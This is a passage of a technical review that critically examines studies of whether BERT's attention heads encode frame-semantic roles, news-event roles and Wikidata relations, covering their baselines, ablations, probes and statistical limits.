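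A head that spread its attention evenly would score higher on shorter sentences, because it would give each token a weight of 1/L, where L is the number of tokens including CLS and SEP. It would score about 0.07 on a sentence with 12 other tokens and about 0.17 on one with four. Without the distribution of sentence lengths, readers cannot tell how far 0.20 is above even attention.

Kovaleva and colleagues add that both scores exceed the 99th percentile of the values for all heads. If those values are the 144 average scores, we learn almost nothing from this comparison, although it sounds like a significance test. The usual formula puts the 99th percentile of 144 values between the second and third highest, so two heads will exceed it whatever the researchers measure. The gap between the second and third heads would be more informative, but the paper shows it only as a difference in colour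 on a heat map.

Chance is a smaller concern, because if a head's weights typically vary by 0.2 from sentence to sentence, its average over 473 sentences has a standard error of only about 0.01. The two heads probably give these pairs more weight than most heads do, but it is harder to explain why.

### "He was becoming agitated"

The paper illustrates both heads with the sentence "He was becoming agitated". In each head, the attention weight from "agitated" to "he" is high. The frame is Emotion_directed, which describes an Experiencer's emotional response to a stimulus or topic, according to PreMOn's online entry. "He" is the Experiencer.

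But "he" is also the subject of the sentence, its first word and its only pronoun. A head that attended to subjects, first words or pronouns would produce the same weight. The sentence is a fair illustration of what the heads do, but it cannot show that they respond to the Experiencer role.

The position of one head makes a simpler explanation more likely. The research group's summary of the paper, republished by TOPBOTS, identifies the two as head 2 in layer 1 and head 6 in layer 7. The paper mentions a head 12 elsewhere, which suggests that the group counts from 1 and layer 1 is the first layer. At that point BERT has not yet combined information from different words, so a token's query and key depend on little more than the token itself and its position.

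A head in the first layer can therefore link "agitated" to a pronoun near the start of the sentence, but its input contains no information about the grammar that connects them. In short English sentences, a pronoun near the start is often the correct one. In "He thought she was agitated", the head could use only the words and their positions to distinguish between "he" and "she". This objection does not apply to the head in layer 7, whose input already reflects the rest of the sentence.

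### The missing comparisons

The distance filter removes only immediate neighbours, so a head could still score well on the 473 sentences by attending to words a small, fixed number of places away, as the fixed-offset baseline does.

Kovaleva and colleagues ran into this problem in another experiment. They looked for heads that link verbs to subjects and nouns to pronouns, but the candidates had diagonal attention maps, so they could not tell whether these heads followed grammar or simply attended to the next or previous token.

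The frame experiment needed a baseline of unlinked word pairs at the same distance. These pairs should also have the same number of tokens, because the largest of three weights tends to be higher than a single weight. For "He was becoming agitated", the comparison pair would have to come from another sentence, since no other two words in this one are three places apart. A score of 0.20 would be poor evidence of a frame relation if the two heads gave unlinked pairs a weight of 0.18, say, but much better evidence if they gave them 0.05. The paper reports neither this baseline nor the scores of an untrained BERT on the same sentences.

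A baseline would help to show that a head tracks semantic relations, but not that it favours one type. Kovaleva and colleagues pooled all core frame elements, so an Experiencer, a buyer and the goods in a sale all count towards the same average. Two very different heads could therefore get the same score, as in this invented example, which assumes equal numbers of agents and things affected.

| | Weight on agents | Weight on things affected | Average |
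|---|---|---|---|
| Head D | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Head E | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Head D might be selective for agents. Head E links predicates to participants of either kind, which is nearly the opposite of specialising in one relation. The published averages are compatible with both patterns.

The 473 sentences were too few to test every frame separately, since FrameNet has more than twice as many frames, but the roles could have been grouped. Baker quotes an early proposal by Charles Fillmore, the linguist behind FrameNet, that the culprit of "rob" and the critic of "criticize" both count as agents. With a handful of such groups, a few hundred sentences might have been enough for a rough comparison. The paper's own conclusion is that the result is "limited evidence" that specialised heads may capture certain types of relation, and it leaves a wider range of relations for later work.

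### Disabling the heads

Kovaleva and colleagues also tested whether BERT uses these heads, which most researchers at the time did not do. They trained BERT further on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests of English language understanding. They then disabled one head at a time by setting all its attention weights to 1/L, where L is the number of tokens in the input. A disabled head still passes on information, but every position receives the same average of all the tokens.

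Disabling either of the two frame heads did not lower accuracy on any of the seven tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that BERT does not rely on this semantic information after training on these tasks.

The result also held for other heads. On every task, disabling certain heads improved performance, and the largest gain from a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC. On MRPC and RTE, disabling a random head helped on average. Disabling the first layer raised the RTE score by 3.2 points but lowered the scores on two other tasks by up to 0.2. If layer 1 is the first layer, RTE accuracy rose when one of the frame heads was disabled along with the other eleven heads in that layer.

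The improvements are less impressive when counted in examples. The sizes in the table below come from Hugging Face's description of the GLUE datasets, and the scores come from Kovaleva and colleagues. The last two columns compare a BERT that started from random weights with one that started from the usual trained weights, after both had the same training on the task.

| Task | What the model judges | Validation examples | Score from random weights | Score from trained weights |
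|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences are equivalent | 408 | 68.3 | 82.3 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | 1,500 | 2.9 | 82.7 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 872 | 80.5 | 92.0 |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 40,430 | 63.2 | 78.6 |
| RTE | Whether one text implies another | 277 | 52.7 | 64.6 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 5,463 | 49.5 | 84.4 |
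| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | 9,815 | 61.0 | 78.6 |

On MRPC, 1.2 points of accuracy is about five sentence pairs, and on RTE, 3.2 points is about nine. Kovaleva and colleagues tried all 144 heads on the same validation examples, so luck may account for a few of those pairs in the best result. Rogers and colleagues cite evidence that GLUE scores vary significantly with the random starting weights and the order of the training data. The evidence that accuracy did not drop is stronger on the large tasks, where half a point is about 50 examples on MNLI and 200 on QQP.

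### What GLUE can reveal about frame roles

A head that finds frame roles can help only with tasks that depend on those roles. Classifying a film review as positive rarely requires knowing who did what to whom. One of the RTE examples that Hugging Face shows pairs "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet" with "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq". The roles are the same in both, so whether the first entails the second depends on the negation.

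Paraphrase tasks could require roles. In one MRPC pair, both sentences report that a man called Amrozi accused his brother. A model that ignored roles would fail if the second sentence had the brother accusing Amrozi. But if few pairs in the dataset differ in this way, comparing the words is nearly always enough, and disabling a role head would hardly change the score. Kovaleva and colleagues do not estimate how many such pairs there are. GLUE also has a hand-built diagnostic set of 1,104 examples for analysing particular linguistic phenomena. It might have been a better test, but it was not among their seven tasks.

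Head 1 in the fourth layer and head 12 in the second were important for both STS-B and RTE. They give high weights to words that occur in both sentences of a pair. Kovaleva and colleagues suggest that comparing sentences word by word is a solid strategy for these tasks. The result also shows that the method can detect the effect of disabling a single head.

The group's summary on TOPBOTS also argues that GLUE requires little knowledge of language because BERT does "disturbingly well" on most of the tasks when it starts from random weights. The scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. On MRPC, the random model's F1 is 81.2 and its accuracy 68.3, which is what a model would get by calling every pair equivalent. On QQP its F1 is 0, so it never correctly identified a duplicate. On RTE and QNLI, which have two possible answers, it is right about half the time, as it would be by guessing.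 Only the scores on film reviews and MNLI, which has three possible answers, show that the model learned much without BERT's original training. The content of the tasks is better evidence that GLUE does not need frame roles.

Other heads may also supply the same information as the disabled one, as the same summary notes. Ruling this out completely would require testing every combination of the 144 heads, about 2 × 10⁴³ in all. Disabling the two frame heads together would have taken one extra run per task, but the paper reports results only for disabling each one separately.

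Kovaleva and colleagues found the two heads in the original BERT but disabled them in fine-tuned copies, and they did not repeat the frame test on those copies. The heads had probably changed little, because on all tasks except QQP, attention changed most in the last two layers.

A more direct test would measure performance on roles themselves. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, do this for small models that predict the next word. The models answer questions about a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?", with an untrained model as the baseline. Disabling neurons that respond to agents made the smaller models worse at the task, but in the larger ones those neurons interfered with it. The neurons are in the networks between the attention layers, so the result does not bear on whether heads specialise. It does show that the effect of disabling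 part of a model can depend on the model's size, even when the task tests roles directly.

### Two conflicting summaries

In their survey, Rogers and colleagues list the frame experiment among "reports of self-attention heads encoding core frame-semantic relations". The word "reports" is somewhat cautious, but "encoding" is a stronger claim than the original paper's "limited evidence". It is also in tension with the group's own summary, where they call it "too rash" to conclude from such tests of the original BERT that it actually encodes the information. They add that, with a model this large, researchers might find similar evidence for any other relation. The survey does not mention that the experiment pooled all the relations or that it lacked a baseline.

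Chizhikova and colleagues give nearly the opposite account of the same experiment, saying that BERT shows "relatively high probing scores" for frame-semantic relations but that there is no evidence that attention maps specialise in particular types. The latest version of the paper reporting the experiment contains no probe trained on frame relations. Its only scores for them are average weights, and a weight of 0.20 is not a high probing score in any ordinary sense. The confusion may come from the original group's own summary, where they use "probes" loosely for studies of this kind. The description better fits Chizhikova and colleagues' own experiment on Wikidata relations, in which their classifier identified relations accurately but they found no head dedicated to any of them.

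Kovaleva and colleagues' remark about specialisation is literally correct, but it could be misread as saying that they looked for heads that gave more weight to one frame relation than to another and found none. They averaged over all the relations, so such heads could have been among the 144 without showing up in the results.

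## Event roles in news text: one head serving many roles

Kovaleva and colleagues pooled every kind of frame element into one average. Gangal and Hovy tested BERT-base on one role at a time, so their results show whether the best head for finding victims, for example, is also the best for finding other roles. The same head is often best for several roles, and one head ranks first for six of the fifteen most frequent roles.

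### Finding the participants in an event

Ebner, Xia and colleagues (2019) introduced RAMS, a dataset of 9,124 events of 139 types, with 65 roles, in *Multi-Sentence Argument Linking*. In each passage, a word or short phrase called the trigger signals the event. For example, "bombarding" signals an airstrike, for which annotators marked an attacker ("Russians"), a target ("rebel outpost"), an instrument ("aircraft") and a place ("Syria"). The phrases that fill these roles are called fillers. Annotators looked for fillers in five sentences, with the trigger in the middle one, and marked the mention closest to the trigger. They found 82% of fillers in the same sentence as the trigger.

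The passages are less varied than news in general. Ebner and colleagues took them from articles that Reddit users posted to a politics forum in 2016, and kept only those that mentioned Russia.

Gangal and Hovy applied the single-head test to event triggers. Given the trigger "airstrike", for example, a head has to pick out the target, "Yemen", from the whole passage. If the filler is a phrase, any word in it counts as correct. They used 924 passages to choose each role's head from the 288 combinations of head and direction.

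They also trained an all-head probe for each role, using the simpler of Clark and colleagues' two designs. It gives each word *j* in the passage a score:

φ(j) = Σₕ wₕ Pₕ(j) + B

Here *h* runs over the 288 head directions, Pₕ(j) is the attention between the trigger and word *j* in direction *h*, and the multipliers wₕ and the constant B are learned. Weights from other words to the trigger come from different rows of the attention map, so Gangal and Hovy rescale them to add up to 1. The constant raises every word's score equally, so it doesn't change which word scores highest, though it can affect training.

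### Accuracy by role

The table shows eight of the fifteen roles. Negative head numbers again mark the reverse direction, here from the other words to the trigger.

| Role | Best head | Random word in passage (%) | Random word in same sentence (%) | Best head (%) | All-head probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communicator | 8,10 | 1.58 | 6.55 | 51.61 | 63.71 |
| Artifact | 4,−6 | 1.86 | 7.62 | 50.42 | 58.82 |
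| Victim | 9,1 | 1.50 | 6.42 | 46.34 | 68.29 |
| Target | 9,1 | 1.78 | 7.30 | 44.61 | 44.61 |
| Instrument | 9,7 | 1.88 | 6.29 | 31.37 | 25.49 |
| Beneficiary | 8,10 | 1.34 | 6.28 | 26.56 | 34.37 |
| Giver | 8,10 | 1.58 | 6.29 | 25.55 | 32.22 |
| Place | 9,1 | 1.67 | 6.84 | 17.77 | 31.93 |

(The paper's abstract gives the top single-head score, 51.61%, to artifact, but in the tables it belongs to communicator.)

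For all fifteen roles, the best head beats both random baselines, usually by a wide margin. But a random word is a weak baseline, because fillers are mostly nouns and names, while much of a sentence is verbs, prepositions and punctuation. If a sentence has six nouns and one of them is the filler, picking a noun at random is right 17% of the time, which is about as good as the best head for place. The annotators also preferred the closest mention, which helps any head that attends to nearby words. Gangal and Hovy report no fixed-offset baseline and no untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from picking nearby nouns.

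Some of the heads' errors barely count as errors. In one passage, the head for communicators picks "he" instead of "Page", but both words refer to the same person. In another, it picks "ambassador", the word just before the annotated name, "Vitaly Churkin".

The probe is more accurate than the best head for twelve roles, equally accurate for target, and less accurate for instrument and origin. Gangal and Hovy suggest that the three exceptions arise because the fillers of these roles are often in other sentences. However, the fillers of destination and place are also often in other sentences, and the probe does much better than the best head for those roles.

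Chance is a simpler explanation. The paper lists a test set of 7,329 passages, but its percentages suggest a much smaller one. The two scores for place match 59 and 106 correct answers out of 332, and the same arithmetic for all fifteen roles gives a total of roughly 1,500 to 1,700 fillers. Ebner and colleagues count 17,026 fillers in the 7,329 passages. The 871 passages that Gangal and Hovy list as their development set contain 2,023, which fits far better. If the scores come from that set, the probe gets only three fewer answers right than the best head out of 51 for instrument, and two fewer out of 66 for origin. The gain for victims is more substantial, at 9 answers out of 41 or 18 out of 82. If Gangal and Hovy also used the development set to choose which version of each probe to keep, as is usual, the probes' scores are slightly too high.

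The probes also had little training data. The 924 training passages contain 2,188 fillers for 62 roles, or about 35 per role, and each probe has 289 parameters. Results for eleven rarer roles are erratic. For prosecutors, the best head scores 58.33% and the probe 16.67%, but for killers the best head scores 14.29% and the probe 47.62%. The head chosen for vehicles never finds one in the test passages. Gangal and Hovy advise taking these results with "a pinch of salt", which seems right.

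### Six roles, one head

Layer 8, head 10 is the best head for defendants, transporters, beneficiaries, givers, communicators and participants. (The paper's text gives the total as seven roles and in one place includes attackers, but its table lists a different head for attackers.) Layer 9, head 1 is best for targets, victims and places. There are eight best heads across all fifteen roles, and these two cover nine of the roles.

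A head that serves several roles can fail when two of them occur in the same event. In "The charity raised money for the refugees", the charity might be the giver and the refugees the beneficiary. The row of attention weights for "raised" is the same whichever role the researcher is looking for, so head 8,10 gives the same word for both roles and can be right about at most one. Gangal and Hovy point this out, and found no passage in which the words filling the two roles overlap.

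This is better evidence about selectivity than anything in the FrameNet experiment. Head 8,10 clearly isn't selective for just givers or just communicators, but it could be selective for something broader. Communicators, givers and transporters are usually the subjects of active verbs, and defendants are often the subjects of passive ones ("was charged"), so a head that linked verbs to their subjects would find many of them. This explanation fits beneficiaries less well, and the paper doesn't compare the head's choices with grammatical subjects. Similarly, targets and victims are both acted on, and in news about wars a country can easily be both the target and the place of an attack.

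The heads for recipients (7,10) and artifacts (4,−6) each rank first for only one role, and either might be selective, but the paper doesn't report their scores on the other fourteen roles. We also don't know how far head 8,10 leads the other heads. If several heads scored nearly as well for givers, it would mean less that head 8,10 also ranked first for communicators.

Later studies of other models differ on how concentrated role information is. Griffiths and Musolesi disabled whole attention layers, and the networks between them, one at a time. In the smaller of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, about 11 of these 24 components accounted for 80% of the total effect on questions about agents. In the larger version, about 21 of 48 did. They conclude that role information becomes more distributed as models grow, although the share of components needed falls slightly, from 47% to 44%. By contrast,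 Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, describe "compact, causally isolated mechanisms" for semantic roles. Neither result implies one head per role, since an attention layer contains many heads and a compact mechanism can include several.

### Invented words

A head might find the place of an event simply because "Russia" is a place name. To test for this, Gangal and Hovy replaced each filler with random letters and digits, keeping its length and its pattern of capitals and digits, so that "Russia-15" might become "Vanjia-24". They left pronouns and other function words alone and averaged the results over five sets of replacements.

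The single heads' accuracy fell sharply for instrument, artifact and origin, fell slightly for eight other roles, and rose for defendant, giver, victim and participant. The probes' accuracy hardly changed for most roles. Gangal and Hovy conclude that the probes rely less on associations between particular words and roles. For the three roles with sharp falls, the best head seems to have depended heavily on the filler being a familiar word. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that heads did worse on grammatical relations between words that rarely occur together.

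The rises are odd, because removing a word's meaning shouldn't make its role easier to find. Gangal and Hovy note that BERT probably splits the invented words into more fragments than the originals. This may partly explain the rises, because the method adds up the weights going to a word's fragments but averages those coming from them. A word with more fragments can therefore collect more attention from a forward head but not from a reversed one. All four roles that improved have forward heads, while two of the three that fell sharply, artifact and origin, have reversed ones. The exception is instrument, which fell sharply despite having a forward head. Fragmentation could still be hiding some of the heads' dependence on familiar words, or exaggerating the differences between roles.

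An invented word may also attract attention just by being strange. Replacing other nouns in the passage as well would control for this and make the test harder for the probes. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) found that probes for grammar performed substantially worse on "Jabberwocky" sentences, which are grammatical but contain invented words. The test for the event probes was easier, because the trigger and everything else around the filler remained ordinary English.

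### Fillers in other sentences

Heads do much worse when the filler is outside the trigger's sentence. Gangal and Hovy thought that words in the same sentence might be drawing attention away from the correct filler. They set the attention weights within the trigger's sentence to zero and rescaled the rest, then chose a new head and trained a new probe for these cases. The table shows the four roles they discuss, with accuracy measured only on fillers in other sentences.

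| Role | Fillers in other sentences (%) | Original best head (%) | New best head (%) | New probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 37.26 | 21.22 | 47.37 | 52.63 |
| Participant | 17.14 | 6.37 | 24.99 | 29.16 |
| Place | 29.52 | 10.18 | 15.31 | 30.61 |
| Origin | 31.82 | 0.00 | 4.76 | 4.76 |

The large improvement for instruments was probably measured on only 19 fillers, of which the new probe found 9 (47.37%). For most of the other roles, it found none. The method also requires knowing in advance that the filler is in another sentence, which Gangal and Hovy call an "unrealistic assumption". If they also masked the trigger's sentence during scoring, some of the gain comes from having fewer wrong answers to choose from.

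The original heads are weak across sentences, as we would expect if they mostly follow grammar. A verb's subject and object are in its own sentence, so a head that finds givers by attending to subjects has no grammatical link to follow when the giver appears two sentences earlier. A head that responded to the role itself should do better, although distance alone might also lower its attention weights.

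BERT's vectors contain information about these distant fillers. Ebner and colleagues trained a network on the vectors to assign roles to fillers it was given, and it did about as well across sentences as within them, with F1 scores between 73.7 and 79.1 at every distance. This task was much easier than the heads' task, because the heads have to search the whole passage for the fillers. When the network had to find the fillers among all short phrases in the passage, its overall F1 on the test set fell to about 6. The heads' low scores across sentences therefore don't show that BERT lacks the information.

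### Different heads in a different BERT

Gangal and Hovy ran most of their tests on uncased BERT, which ignores capital letters. When they repeated the search on the cased version, the best head for a role was usually different. The uncased model's best heads were more accurate for most roles, but not for attackers, victims or artifacts.

The finding about head 8,10 therefore applies to only one trained model. But a different head number in the cased model doesn't necessarily mean that it lacks a similar head. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with their matrices would leave the model's output unchanged. With so few examples per role, the search could also pick a different head by chance if several were nearly tied. Researchers would need to compare the heads' attention maps on the same text to distinguish these possibilities.

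Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, using models similar to GPT-2. They trained each design repeatedly from different random starting values, then matched each head with the head in the same layer of another copy that had the most similar attention maps. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity (1 means identical maps) was about 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. In models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was generally 40% to 80% of the way through. Most of the best heads for event roles are in layers 7 to 9 of BERT, 67% to 83% of the way through, so they may well be among the less reproducible.

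Even very simple heads can appear in different places in different copies of a model. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word. Across copies with different random starting values, these heads emerged at similar times in training but often in different places in the network.

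## Wikidata relations: accurate classification without dedicated heads

Gangal and Hovy gave a head one word of a related pair and checked whether it found the other. In 2022 Chizhikova and colleagues reversed the task by training a classifier to name the relation between two words already known to be related, using the attention weights between them from all 144 heads at once. The classifier picked the right one of 95 Wikidata relation types about 86% of the time, but it may have done so by recognising the word that names the relation. The researchers found no heads dedicated to particular types, though they did not test heads one at a time.

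### From a sentence to 864 numbers

The examples come from a dataset that Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2018), in *T-REx*, built by automatically matching 11 million Wikidata facts to the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. Each example is a triplet, made up of two entities and a word that expresses the relation between them. "Moscow is the capital of Russia" gives the triplet Russia, Moscow and "capital", with the label P36. Chizhikova and colleagues dropped all triplets whose relation had no word of its own in the text, and sampled the rest so that the 95 types were balanced. (They call the two entities "head" and "tail", which has nothing to do with attention heads.)

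In one attention head, the weights for the six ordered pairs might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Moscow | 0.02 |
| Moscow | Russia | 0.10 |
| Russia | capital | 0.55 |
| capital | Russia | 0.40 |
| Moscow | capital | 0.30 |
| capital | Moscow | 0.05 |

The rest of each word's attention goes to itself, to "is", "the" and "of", and to CLS and SEP. The classifier's only input from the sentence is the 864 weights from all the heads. Only 288 of these link Moscow and Russia directly, and the other 576 are weights to or from the word "capital".

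Chizhikova and colleagues average the weights going to a word's fragments, whereas Clark and colleagues add them up. Averaging tends to give a long, rare name lower weights than a short one, so the 864 numbers also contain some information about how BERT splits the names.

### Detecting a relation and naming it

Chizhikova and colleagues trained two logistic regressions, which are about the simplest classifiers available. The first estimates the probability that a triplet expresses any relation at all:

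p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σₖ wₖxₖ)))

Here the xₖ are the 864 attention weights, and training determines the multipliers wₖ and the constant b. The positive examples are annotated triplets, and the negative examples are triplets picked at random from the same sentences.

The second classifier names the relation. It has a separate set of multipliers for each type *r*, computes a score from them, and picks the type with the highest score:

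sᵣ = bᵣ + Σₖ wᵣₖxₖ

With 95 types, this comes to 95 × 865 = 82,175 learned numbers. The results on held-out triplets are below. Macro F1 is the average F1 score across the 95 types.

| Task | Measure | Trained BERT | Untrained BERT | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a relation | Accuracy | 0.902 | 0.498 | 0.5 |
| Naming the relation | Macro F1 | 0.863 | 0.018 | about 0.01 |

(Elsewhere in the paper they give the first accuracy as 0.86, without explaining the difference.)

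The untrained model is useless for both tasks, probably because its attention is spread almost evenly across tokens. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024), an image model with random weights attends equally to every token. If an untrained BERT does roughly the same, all 864 numbers are close to 1/L in a sentence of L tokens. Real and random triplets from the same sentence would look alike, so the first classifier would be right half the time, as it was.

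The detection score is hard to interpret because the random triplets may have been easy to reject. Chizhikova and colleagues do not say whether the triplets had to contain plausible parts of speech. If they didn't, some would have included words like "the" and "of". Related words are also likely to be closer together than three random words, and the paper has no baseline that uses only distance.

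### The collapse on raw text

Naming the relation between given words is much easier than finding related words in a text. To test the harder task, Chizhikova and colleagues listed every plausible triplet in each sentence, allowing noun groups and pronouns as entities, and verbs and noun groups as relation words. The first classifier then filtered the triplets, and the second labelled their relations. The researchers kept a triplet only if both classifiers' confidence scores were high enough.

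The best of six combinations of confidence thresholds had an F1 of 0.176. About one in seven of the triplets it returned was right (a precision of 0.135), and it found 28% of the annotated ones. A stricter threshold for the first classifier raised precision to 0.169 but lowered recall from 0.28 to 0.178.

Results were far worse for long sentences:

| Sentence length (tokens) | Average number of candidates | Precision | Recall | F1 |
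|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 20 | 0.433 | 0.487 | 0.458 |
| 10–20 | 118 | 0.163 | 0.304 | 0.212 |
| 20–40 | 841 | 0.061 | 0.218 | 0.095 |
| 40–70 | 4,169 | 0.019 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 70–100 | 17,601 | 0.006 | 0.101 | 0.011 |
| 100–150 | 61,166 | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.0005 |

The number of candidate triplets grows roughly with the cube of the number of tokens, rather than exponentially, as Chizhikova and colleagues describe it, because a triplet has three places to fill. Going from about 15 tokens to about 30 multiplies the number of candidates by seven, and exactly cubic growth would multiply it by eight.

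The number of real triplets stays about the same, so false candidates soon far outnumber them. Suppose a sentence has 841 candidates, two of them real, and the first classifier judges 90% of each kind correctly. On average it keeps 1.8 real triplets and about 84 false ones, so its precision is 2%. On a test set with equal numbers of real and false triplets, the same classifier would have a precision of 90%.

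Some of the "false" triplets are probably true, since Chizhikova and colleagues found sentences in which T-REx had missed several relations. Better filtering also helps. In a separate comparison that ranked candidates by the first classifier's confidence, their system's F1 on T-REx was 0.312, compared with 0.276 for REBEL, a model trained specifically to extract relations. They attribute the difference mainly to their system's ability to handle pronouns. On DocRED, another dataset built from Wikipedia, their system scored 0.208 and REBEL scored 0.503.

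The low scores on raw text are therefore weak evidence that BERT's attention lacks information about relations. But the score of 0.863 doesn't show that attention picks out related words, because the classifier was given the right three words in that test.

### The search for dedicated heads

To find out whether heads specialise, Chizhikova and colleagues examined the multipliers in the second classifier. Each relation type has 864 of them, one for each pair of words in each head. If the classifier relied on the same weights in the same way for two relations, their lists of multipliers should be similar. They measured this with the cosine distance, which for two lists *u* and *v* is

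1 − (u·v) / (|u||v|)

where |u| is the length of *u*, the square root of u·u. The distance depends on the proportions of the numbers and ignores their overall size. With only three multipliers per relation, "mother" might have (2, 1, 0), "father" (4, 2, 0) and "date of birth" (0, 0, 3). The distance between "mother" and "father" would be 0, and the distance from either to "date of birth" would be 1.

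They then used agglomerative clustering, which starts with 95 separate relations and repeatedly joins the closest groups. The resulting tree mostly makes sense. Father, mother, spouse and child are close together, as are the dates of birth, death, publication and first performance. Screenwriter, director, author and composer are neighbours. Another branch groups the places of birth, death and burial with "educated at" and "country of citizenship".

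The classifier's mistakes follow a similar pattern, since it often confuses the relations for writers, composers and screenwriters. It does worse on abstract relations such as "has part" than on factual ones such as "place of burial". When Chizhikova and colleagues merged the closest relation types into one, F1 rose from 0.86 to at most about 0.93.

Merging types according to Wikidata's own hierarchy lowered F1. The researchers suggest that Wikidata's categories may not match the way language models organise relations, but the drop is weak evidence for this. Merging two labels can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse, so the drop must come either from retraining the classifier on the merged types or from averaging F1 over a different set of types.

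Chizhikova and colleagues conclude from the multipliers that there is "no strict mapping" between heads and relation types, and that BERT encodes each type through a combination of heads. Gangal and Hovy's finding that one head was best for six event roles is consistent with this. But the clustering can't show whether they are right, because "mother" and "father" would end up together whether the classifier relied on one head for both or on the same hundred heads. Chizhikova and colleagues also don't define a strict mapping or print the multipliers for individual heads. Because heads carry overlapping information, a head can track a relation and still get a small multiplier.

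A more direct test would be to train the same classifier on one head at a time, using only that head's six weights. For "capital of", researchers could also check whether a head gives more weight to pairs like Moscow and Russia than to other city-country pairs, such as Kazan and Russia. Without such tests, the paper supports the claim that the 95 relations do not each have a dedicated head. Its stronger claim, that "there are no individual relation-specific heads", goes beyond the evidence, because this analysis could have missed a few selective heads.

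### Layers and hidden states

Chizhikova and colleagues also tested each layer separately by setting the attention weights from the other eleven to zero. Layers 4 and 10 were the most informative, both for extracting triplets and for naming relations. The researchers contrast this result with earlier work that placed semantic information mainly in the higher layers.

The paper does not specify whether the classifiers were retrained for each layer. If they weren't, a layer could score badly just because the original classifiers had learned to combine its weights with those from other layers. The scores would then measure how much the classifiers relied on each layer, which may differ from how much information the layer contains.

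For comparison, they trained classifiers on BERT's hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. These classifiers identified the relation with an F1 above 0.99 at every layer. The researchers report that the first layers were again more informative than the last, but all twelve scores lie within one point of each other, so the ranking means little.

Chizhikova and colleagues are inconsistent about how attention compares with hidden states. In the abstract on the publisher's website, they call attention scores "nearly as expressive" as the layers' outputs, and they make a similar claim in the paper's own abstract. In the conclusion and on their poster, they call attention weights "not as informative". The conclusion fits the numbers better, since attention reaches an F1 of 0.863 and the hidden states score above 0.99.

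### The word that names the relation

The near-perfect scores from hidden states are suspicious. After the first layer, BERT has combined information from different words only once, and each vector still depends heavily on its own word. If these vectors are enough to identify 95 relations almost without error, the relation can probably be identified from the words alone in most cases.

The way T-REx was made explains why. Elsahar and colleagues' software marks a relation word when it matches the name of a Wikidata property or one of the property's listed alternatives. In a sample record on the *T-REx* website, the words "bordered by" indicate property P47, "shares border with". Only one of the dataset's three matching methods records where the relation word appears, so Chizhikova and colleagues' triplets presumably come from that method. Anyone with Wikidata's list of names could look up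 "capital" and answer P36 without reading the rest of the sentence. The lookup would fail only when properties share a word, such as "born", which might refer to a date or a place.

Requiring the relation word makes the labels more reliable. Human judges found that only 40% of Elsahar and colleagues' matches for "capital" were correct when a sentence just had to mention both entities, but all were correct when it also had to contain a matching relation word. However, the requirement also ties the labels to particular words, which is a problem for an experiment about whether attention represents the relation.

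The classifier does not receive the word "capital" directly, but the attention weights depend on it, since "capital" and "mother" have different queries and keys. Chizhikova and colleagues may be right that attention weights are less able than hidden states to represent such surface cues. Even so, across 144 heads and four pairs that include the relation word, each word could easily leave a recognisable pattern.

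The paper's comparisons suggest that the relation word matters. Chizhikova and colleagues tried all 63 combinations of the six pairs. A classifier that used only the weights from the second entity to the relation word ("Moscow" to "capital") did better than one that used only the weights from the first entity to the second ("Russia" to "Moscow"). Dropping either direction between the two entities lowered the F1 on raw text from 0.176 to 0.173 or 0.170, while dropping any of the four pairs that include the relation word lowered it to 0.169 or less. These differences are small but consistent. Chizhikova and colleagues point out that if both entities are people, only the relation word can distinguish a mother from a father or a spouse.

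Key words can contribute a lot to classifying relations, as work on a similar task shows. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, trained probes to name relations such as cause and effect between two nouns. The probe's F1 was 55.7 with vectors for the two nouns alone, taken from an earlier language model called ELMo, and 77.8 with ELMo's full context-dependent vectors. Adding an unordered list of the words in the sentence closed more than 70% of that gap, since a word like "caused" often identifies the relation.

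Chizhikova and colleagues rely on the untrained BERT to show that their classifiers measure BERT's knowledge. But an untrained model has learned nothing about individual words, and if its attention is nearly even, the weights hardly differ between "capital" and "mother". The untrained model's failure shows that the classifiers need something BERT learned in training, which could be how Moscow is related to Russia in the sentence or just a distinctive pattern of attention to and from the word "capital".

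They call the untrained model a "random initialization control task", citing Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Hewitt and Liang's own control tasks work differently, and were proposed as a complement to untrained models. They assign every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the probe to predict it, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words. On ELMo's vectors, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, but it also got 71.2% of the random labels right.

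A similar control for Wikidata relations would assign each relation word a random label, so "capital" might always be labelled "spouse". If the classifier learned these labels about as well as the real ones, its score of 0.863 would be poor evidence that attention represents relations.

Researchers could also keep some relation words out of training. *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) describes how classifiers trained on pairs such as dog–animal and cat–animal may learn only that "animal" is usually a category, and then accept any pair that contains it. The remedy is to use different vocabularies for training and testing. A classifier that had learned P36 from sentences with "capital" could be tested on sentences with "seat of government". Chizhikova and colleagues tested on held-out triplets, but they do not report separating the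 vocabularies, so "capital" could appear in both the training and test data.

### The types of the entities

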